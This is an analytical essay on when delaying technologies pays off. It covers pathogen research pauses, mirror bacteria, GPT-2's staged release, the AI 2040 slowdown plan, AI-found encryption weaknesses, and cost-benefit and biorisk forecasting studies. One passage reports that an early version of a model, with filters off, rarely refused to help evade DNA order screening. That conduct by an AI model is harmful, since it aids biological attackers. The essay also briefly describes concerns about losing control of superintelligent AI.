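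The NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits of this research. Its 2016 analysis, about a thousand pages long, mostly estimated how much riskier one experiment was than another, because there was too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to reliably estimate the overall chance of a pandemic. A federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra review. In December 2017 the government adopted a new review process and the NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted three years and two months.

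The pause on pathogen research applied only to federal money. Sandberg describes how private funders kept paying for embryonic stem cell research when the US government restricted its funding, and how some states provided money to keep researchers from moving abroad. Pathogen research was less likely to find other funding because it had fewer commercial uses, but a laboratory in another country could still have continued it.

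A second pause began in May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in any of several listed ways, and ended federal support for such work in countries like China and Iran. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research funding for up to five years. The order covered many more pathogens than the earlier pause, and in mid-2025 the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, many of them on tuberculosis.

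Under the order, the suspension would last at least until the White House wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline, so the research stayed suspended for longer than planned.

Both pauses were to end when officials adopted a policy, which is a weaker condition than a finding that the research is safe or that a vaccine is ready. The length of such a pause depends on how quickly officials work. A late policy prolongs the delay even if nobody is learning anything, while research may resume under an early one before anyone has answered the original question.

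Expected progress had little influence on either decision. The 2014 announcement and the 2025 order discuss accidents, oversight and national security, but not how soon researchers could answer the same scientific questions with safer methods, which is what someone applying the central claim would most want to know.

### Mirror life

Many molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

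In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably miss many signs of infection by mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble with mirror bacteria too. If mirror bacteria could grow outside the laboratory, they might infect people, animals and plants in many parts of the world, and there might be no way to remove them.

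The 38 signers recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They thought making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require a large investment and scientific breakthroughs. Kate Adamala, a leading signer, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the work.

Stopping at this early stage reduces the losses, because no companies, patients or users depend on mirror bacteria. The main expected benefit is drugs that break down slowly because the body's enzymes do not fit them. Chemists can make the mirror molecules for these drugs without any living cell, and the 38 wanted that research to continue. Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to the first premise of the informal argument, since people who wait can still expect most of the benefits, though from an existing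 substitute rather than a transformation.

Some scientists consider the warning premature, because nobody has yet built even an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food in a world whose nutrients mostly have the wrong handedness. According to the technical report, however, some common nutrients have no handedness. Making a mirror bacterium to settle the question could itself cause the disaster, so both sides have to rely on theory and on tests with harmless parts, a way of learning while waiting that suits dangerous pathogens.

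Researchers also disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Banning the ribosome would give up some benefits, while banning only the finished cell would leave less time to react if somebody ignored the ban. Publishing the warning also alerted possible attackers to the danger, as the mousepox paper had done, but scientists and funders could hardly have agreed to avoid mirror bacteria without knowing why.

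Several groups have since supported the recommendation. In February 2025, participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Neither is legally binding.

Sandberg describes a precedent for banning a weapon before any army has used it in battle, the 1995 United Nations protocol on blinding laser weapons. The protocol has had wide support, although some countries have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment. Mirror bacteria meet Sandberg's second condition better than most technologies, because almost nobody wants them. They meet the first condition only for now. If biology advanced ten times as fast, work that now takes a decade would take a year, and many more laboratories might soon be able to do it.

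### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one in November.

In its announcement of GPT-2, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it wanted to give people more time to discuss the consequences. In August 2019 two graduate students released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A rough equivalent was therefore available six months after the announcement, three months before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2.

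OpenAI and its partners used the delay for research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version scored 6.72, so releasing the full version added little to the risk of convincing fakes. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Another group found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

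OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model seems to have caused little harm, although critics complained that outside researchers could not check the company's claims. It may also have prevented little harm, since GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. OpenAI learned mainly from partners who had access to the full model and from the public's use of the smaller versions, so the case is more an example of a limited trial than of waiting. The trial worked because each version was only somewhat more capable than the last and the company could stop between versions, though it could not have recalled one that turned out to be harmful.

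### The 2023 letter and the plan for 2040

The open letter of March 2023, which asked AI developers to pause for at least six months, had much less effect. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, collected more than 30,000 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading company agreed to pause. Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, that December, and Musk started his own AI company.

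The signers based their case on speed, arguing that companies were developing AI faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. But they offered no way to check who was complying, and the race models in the previous section suggest that without such checks, even companies willing to pause might have continued.

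In April 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He had criticised the letter calling for a pause, so OpenAI's decision was probably not a response to it. An observer who looked only at OpenAI's training runs could have mistaken an ordinary gap between models for a sign that the letter had worked.

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (July 2026) proposed a much longer delay, with far more elaborate arrangements to support it. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and development continues slowly until 2040. They recommend this course but do not predict that it will happen.

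The full plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies on AI companies making their research public. This would let governments see what was happening and enforce limits, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should be open about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Openness would reduce the hidden progress that makes rivals unwilling to slow down. It would also help anyone outside the agreement build a dangerous system, unless governments could find and control the necessary computers. The plan's proposed deterrent against cheating is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat modelled on nuclear deterrence.

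Kokotajlo and colleagues want more time for two reasons. They do not expect people to keep control of superintelligent systems if the race continues, and they worry that even if a company did align its systems, a tiny group might gain power over everyone else. Axios reports that they want to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This combines two of the aims described at the start, a later date and smaller steps.

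A delay would sacrifice less than it might seem, because weaker AI would continue to spread. The scenario still has extraordinary economic growth, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are not really against growth, and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

Ten years is still a long time for people who are old or ill. At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die in that time. In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay is about ten years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, but less than a year if it starts at 20%. Much of the dispute over the plan is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be in 2030 and how much safety research would achieve in the extra decade.

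People propose this plan because they expect a transformation soon. The central claim does not support the plan, however, because carrying it out would postpone the transformation itself.

Governments have not adopted the plan. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would actually be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Cryptography uses difficult mathematics to keep messages, payments and passwords private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with its AI. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other applied to a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use at the time, and the company published both.

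On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings, did not publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery, and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop cryptographic attacks.

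The government had issued its own warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American networks, still urged operators of those networks to move to newer encryption faster. The public found this confusing. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin plunged. People who withhold a dangerous method still have to say enough to persuade others to defend themselves.

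This is a better case for secrecy than most, because the defence already exists. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The delay can therefore end once the systems at risk have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Many other organisations will take longer, and switching does not protect messages that someone has already copied to decrypt later.

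The secret may not last that long. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If other developers could repeat the discoveries as soon as their models were good enough, they might do so before even Anthropic and OpenAI had finished switching. This assumption is pessimistic, because those developers would also have to look in the right places and spend enough on computing. But two companies had already found weaknesses independently, so the discoveries probably do not depend on one exceptional team.

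The US government also asked for a pause in the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three companies had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had stopped, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so. According to Geo News, one of the sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October and had lost nearly two months. If the estimate of a 90-day American lead is right, that is about two thirds of it.

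Withholding a method is easier to justify than stopping the search for weaknesses. Defenders can replace a weak system without knowing exactly how to attack it, but they need to know which systems are weak. Cryptographers also come to trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. One advantage of a pause is that it produces no new results for anyone to steal. It makes most sense if the companies' security is poor and rivals are far behind, and much less sense if rivals are close.

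The NSA is also considering permanent rules, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and a right to see important findings first. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead, and that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics.

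Soghoian's view has some historical support. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and largely failed, which Sandberg attributes to how easily people could copy code and trade it over the internet. The present case differs in that the search for new weaknesses seems to need advanced models and a great deal of computing, which only a few companies have, and the government can ask those companies to stop. But once somebody finds a weakness, the method may fit in a short document. Controls are therefore more likely to work on the search than on a result that has already leaked.

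Secrecy can also do harm after it ends. In the United States, officials can order inventors to keep a patent secret to protect national security. Sandberg cites evidence that such orders kept inventions from the public but also reduced later invention and commercial use, even after officials lifted them.

Fast progress made the findings more dangerous, which encouraged the government to slow research, but it also encouraged everyone to hurry with the defence because any secret was likely to last less time. The companies gave more weight to the second effect. They pointed out in their statement that AI was advancing quickly and that American laboratories were not the only ones developing it.

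### Few cases and no comparison

Nobody in these cases held back a technology because they expected a transformation to soon provide its benefits another way. The cases are therefore some evidence of whether people can delay a technology, but they hardly test the central claim about when people should.

The record also has too few cases to distinguish a safe technology from one with a small chance of catastrophe, which is the kind of risk in dispute. Work that resumed after a pause has not led to any known disaster, but that does not show that the fears were exaggerated. If four technologies each carried the 2% one-off risk from the earlier worked example, there would be a 92% chance that none caused a disaster. Even if each carried a 50% risk, all four would be harmless one time in sixteen.

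No one can observe what would have happened without the delay, either. Governments agreed in 1977 not to use weather modification as a weapon, and Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. The ban may have helped, or the technology may not work well enough for anyone to want it. Useful technologies can also arrive late when nobody is holding them back. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. If a safety committee had asked for a pause in 1928, people might well have attributed the whole eleven-year delay to that request.

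Sandberg finds that China's bans on sea trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, often cited as proof that a state can stop a technology for centuries, are both highly debatable examples. In the Ottoman case, Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive ban.

Successful restraint may also leave no public record. If a scientist thinks of a dangerous experiment and decides against it, historians will probably never know. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and that officials keep much of this scrutiny secret. The encryption pause became public only because sources talked to reporters. A count of known cases will therefore miss many successes and many failures, since a government has little reason to announce that someone ignored its request.

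The losses from delay can be just as hard to see. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A, a group of bacteria that, according to Grace, killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, because no vaccine had been fully developed.

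## Measured gains from earlier development and measured risks

Economists have tried to count losses like those from the missing strep A vaccine and compare them with the chance of a disaster. In one of the broadest attempts, first drafted in 2023, Clancy asks what would happen if all science stopped for a year and then resumed. People would get new medicines later and be slightly poorer, but they would also spend one less year in what he calls the time of perils, when small groups can engineer viruses far deadlier than any in nature.

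### The value of a year of science

Clancy begins with a parent who can postpone the time of perils by a year for a child about to be born. If the child died during that extra dangerous year, the grandchild would never be born, so two lives are at risk. The benefits of a year's science spread so slowly that only the grandchild receives them. Let d be the extra chance of dying in a dangerous year, and let x and y be the proportions by which science improves the grandchild's life through income and health. The two sides balance when

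2d = x + y.

Clancy's inputs are:

- **Income:** A year of science raises all later incomes by about 0.25%. He counts a year of healthy life as 2 units of welfare, on a scale where 1% more income adds about 0.01 units. That gives x = 0.25% ÷ 2 = 0.125%.
- **Health:** World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with 56% of the rise, or 0.19 years. That gives y = 0.19 ÷ 72.8 ≈ 0.26%.

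The break-even risk is therefore (0.125% + 0.26%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.19% a year. Clancy thinks the true figure could be half or twice that.

His full models cover the whole population and all later generations. The break-even risk is 0.15% if health keeps improving steadily, and 0.13% in a more realistic version where the gains shrink as lifespans approach 120 years. In a population of eight billion, 0.13% is more than ten million extra deaths a year, roughly the toll of Covid-19 in 2021.

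Clancy bases the estimate of the danger on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 biosecurity experts exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. Clancy converted their answers into an added yearly risk of death. The last two columns compare a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

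| Source of the estimate | Added yearly risk of death | Return with steady health gains | Return with shrinking health gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

Science is clearly worth having in every row of the table, although its value is more than a quarter lower under the experts' forecast. The result hardly depends on when the danger starts. If the danger began next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even risk in the first model would fall only from 0.15% to 0.13%.

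Delaying one technology gives up much less than pausing all science. If a dangerous line of research supplies a tenth of the benefits and all of the danger, the break-even risk in the parent's calculation falls to about 0.019%, which is half the experts' forecast but nine times the superforecasters'. The same evidence can therefore support science in general and, on the experts' figures, a pause in one part of it. Clancy allows for such exceptions and names gain-of-function research, the kind of pathogen work that the US government has twice paused.

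Some of Clancy's inputs are now out of date. Researchers have since collected newer forecasts of biological risk and tested how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Clancy also assumed a 1.6% yearly chance of transformative AI, or about 27.5% by 2043. Many people now expect it sooner, as in Kokotajlo and Larsen's 2030 scenario.

### Changing the date of the transformation

Timing matters a great deal in Clancy's model because the danger comes before the benefits. He estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a useful technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. The time of perils begins after 15 years.

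Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. Most of this chance comes from AI, and the rest from extinction by other causes or a major break in economic growth. What happens after such a change does not affect the comparison, so the 2% works like a discount rate. Higher rates in his first model give the following results.

| Yearly chance that old trends end | Chance they last until the danger begins | Chance they last until the benefits arrive | Break-even risk of death |
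|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 22% | 0.15% |
| 3% | 63% | 11% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 46% | 2% | 0.014% |
| 10% | 21% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |

At 5% a year, the break-even risk is below the experts' forecast of 0.0385%, so a pause in science would be worthwhile by their figures. At 10%, it is also below the superforecasters' forecast. This supports the central claim, because a nearer transformation makes the benefits of today's science matter less but leaves much of the danger.

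The result depends heavily on the 74-year lag. A finished technology starts to help people much sooner (a malaria gene drive might do so within a few years of release), so a transformation in the near future removes far less of the benefit. The model also assumes that pausing science would not delay the transformation.

### Golden Rice

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, but no country was growing it commercially when Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) published *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*.

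Wesseler and Zilberman used an option-value model, in which a government that fears permanent harm should approve a crop only when its benefits exceed its expected costs by a margin. They estimated the health benefits for India and calculated that delay made sense only if the government believed the crop's costs were at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They put the loss from the delay at about 1.4 million years of healthy life.

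The $199 million measures what would explain the delay, not any harm from the rice, so it cannot show that India was right to wait. The health estimate is closer to a measurement, but it depends on how many families would eat the rice and how much vitamin A they would absorb. In an earlier study, Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) estimated that Golden Rice could remove between about 9% and 59% of India's disease burden from vitamin A deficiency.

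Critics also dispute what caused the delay. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, argued that opposition was not the main obstacle, because plant breeders did not yet have a variety of Golden Rice that grew well enough for farmers. Bollinedi and colleagues (2017) later found some evidence for this when they crossed one version of Golden Rice with a popular Indian variety and got stunted, low-yielding plants, because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

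If the crop was not ready for half of the decade and the losses were spread evenly, regulators' caution could account for at most 0.7 million of the lost years. That would still be a large loss from delaying a crop with no demonstrated harm to health. But counting every year after an invention as avoidable delay overstates what faster approval could have achieved.

### Slower approval of medicines

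Medicines provide better evidence, because regulators record drug approvals and withdrawals. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that, even on extreme assumptions, drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons took about 56,000 years of life.

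Faster approval was clearly better on those figures, but they may omit harms from drugs that stayed on the market, and speed can affect the quality of reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

The right amount of caution also depends on how much harm the disease does while patients wait. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a useful one. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They found that regulators should accept a chance of about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate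 cancer, which is usually less deadly.

Waiting has sometimes prevented a disaster. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more safety data on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. American regulators learned of the harm because other countries had used the drug first.

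The figure of 56,000 lost years is fairly small partly because companies could withdraw the dangerous drugs. The same calculation would be misleading for a self-spreading organism, because its harm would continue after regulators reversed their decision.

### Liability and medical implants

In the late 1980s, patients whose jaw implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. The implants' manufacturer went bankrupt, so DuPont became the obvious target. It won most of the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

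*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for implant materials did not fall noticeably, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

This is unusually good evidence that legal risk can slow a technology, because the other devices provide a comparison that the pauses in biology and AI lack. But patents do not measure health, so nobody knows how many of the missing implants would have helped patients or how many would have failed like the jaw implants. The study also shows that liability can slow work on far more than the product that caused the harm, so using liability against one dangerous line of research could slow other research too.

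### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Evidence about present danger is harder to collect. One way is to test whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The AI companies' filters for dangerous biological questions were off.

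The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, and the main measure of success was completing three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

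The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

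AI makes a much bigger difference in biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. If a lack of this skill is the main barrier, better chatbots may not remove it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reading the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks.

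In the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a 21% success rate for the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right materials and method. The others had often gone wrong because the AI gave them bad advice. The success rate among the 29 was 41%, but this may be too high for the whole group, since the people who went wrong earlier might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

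According to Rodriguez and colleagues, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. The repeat would still leave out parts of a real attack, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

A new AI model is not necessarily much more dangerous than the last. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes OpenAI's latest model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. SecureBio also found that an early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused to help people evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release, a repair that a company can make while it still controls the model.

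### Forecasts of biological catastrophe

Researchers have to ask people for their judgement to estimate the probability of a pandemic. Laboratory trials and tests of AI models don't give this probability, because it also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and what stops them.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

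A follow-up test showed that AI had already matched such a team, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. This is a reason to take the higher figure seriously, but also to be careful with everyone's forecasts, since people who knew the field misjudged what AI could already do.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts lowered their estimate to 0.4% if governments and companies adopted two kinds of safeguard. Developers would keep the leading models under their own control and protect them against people who try to trick them, and companies that make DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. If the experts are right, these safeguards would remove most of the added risk without delaying the models. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported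 in early 2026 that American law still did not require DNA screening.

The 1.5% is a yearly chance of an epidemic, so it cannot be used directly in Clancy's calculation, which counts deaths. AI raises that chance by 1.2 percentage points. If each extra epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would cause 1,200 expected deaths a year, far below Clancy's break-even of more than ten million. To reach the break-even, each extra epidemic would have to kill about 880 million people on average, so the result depends on how deadly the worst epidemics would be.

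Groups of forecasters disagree most about those cases. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares superforecasters with experts on biological risk in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute later questioned a panel of experts in May and June 2026, and four leading AI models in September. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports both sets of answers. In the table, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

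| Event | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.8% (superforecasters) | 3% (biological risk experts) |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% (superforecasters) | 1% (biological risk experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% (expert panel) | 8.5% (AI models) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 2% (expert panel) | 6% (AI models) |

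The estimates in the first two rows differ by a factor of about four for a catastrophe and a hundred for extinction. The AI models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model matched superforecasters on a general forecasting test in July 2026, but such tests use questions that people can check fairly soon, so they provide little evidence of how well a model forecasts events decades away.

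Some surveys give much higher estimates because they count less severe outcomes as catastrophes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. With practical safeguards, that number fell to 5. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that a catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A $100 billion loss is serious, but it is not the kind of disaster that would justify Clancy's pause.

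### Why harms from delay are easier to count

Researchers can try a new malaria treatment in a few districts to estimate how many deaths it would prevent. They can use similar methods to count the patients who died before a drug arrived. These estimates contain errors, but researchers can correct them with new data within a few years.

There is very little data about biological attacks. Transformer quotes the researcher Steph Batalis as saying that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. The worst in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Batalis says that with so few cases, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, and almost none of them attack anyone. If motive is rarer than knowledge, spreading knowledge may add less risk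 than it seems to, unless it reaches the few who have the motive.

Waiting for more data would not settle the dispute soon. Clancy's experts put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at about 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, while his superforecasters put it at about 0.06%. Someone who gives each group an even chance of being right should raise her confidence in the superforecasters only to about 52% after twenty years without such a pandemic. For the forecasts of extinction, another century of survival would raise that confidence from 50% to less than 51%.

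Checking expert forecasts of lesser events gives a little evidence of their accuracy. Clancy cites a study in which experts forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. He takes this as a sign that experts are too pessimistic. But if the true average were 2.75 attacks per decade, about 24% of decades would still have one attack or none.

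Clancy has two other reasons for trusting the superforecasters more. People who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, which suggests that they understood the opposing arguments. And people who worried most about AI put the chance of a disaster from asteroids and other natural causes at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% among those who worried least. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so general pessimism probably explains part of the difference. But this gap does not show which group is nearer the truth about pathogens, since general optimism in the less worried group would also produce it.

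Measuring the harms of delay better than the risks of development can bias a decision toward going ahead. An official who counts only what she can measure will include patients who died waiting but leave out a small chance that the technology kills everyone. Accepting any frightening forecast biases her toward delay instead, because some forecast will always give a probability high enough to justify waiting.

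The benefits are also harder to measure when the technology is transformative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast that rapid AI progress could add ten years to life expectancy. That is about fifty times the gain Clancy credits to a year of ordinary science, but nobody has observed it. People weighing a malaria drug can compare counted deaths with a guess about harm, but for superintelligence, as in Bostrom's 2026 model, both the benefits and the harms are guesses.

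### How one probability changes the verdict

Clancy's calculation so far leaves out extinction, which would destroy everything that might come after the time of perils. To include it, he measures the value of the future in years of welfare for everyone alive today. In his more realistic model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 such years, or 11 days, if the superforecasters are right about the danger, and about 8 days if the experts are right. He compares this benefit with the chance that an extra year in the time of perils ends humanity.

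Suppose the future is worth 1,000 years of the world's present welfare.

| Forecast | Yearly risk of extinction | Gain from a year of science | Expected loss from extinction | Better choice | Value of the future at which a pause breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 11 days | 0.6 days | Continue science | About 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,375 | 8 days | 83 days | Pause science | About 95 years |

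The loss differs about 140-fold between the two rows, while the gain is nearly the same. The choice between two groups of forecasters, one of which had only 14 members, affects the answer far more than all of the work on incomes, lifespans and the spread of technology.

Discounting does not remove the disagreement. If the population stays constant and incomes grow at 1% a year, a future discounted at 1.4% a year is worth about 95 years of present welfare. On the experts' figures, anyone with a discount rate below 1.4% should therefore favour a pause, while on the superforecasters' figures the rate must be below about 0.05%.

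Someone unsure which group to believe can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely that group is to be right. If she values the future at 1,000 years, she should favour a pause when she gives the experts more than about a 12% chance of being right. Clancy gives them 25%, which on its own would justify a pause. But he also sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would come too late, and a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the danger. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science makes extinction more likely and the experts are right about the size of the risk, which is below the 12% threshold, so science should continue.
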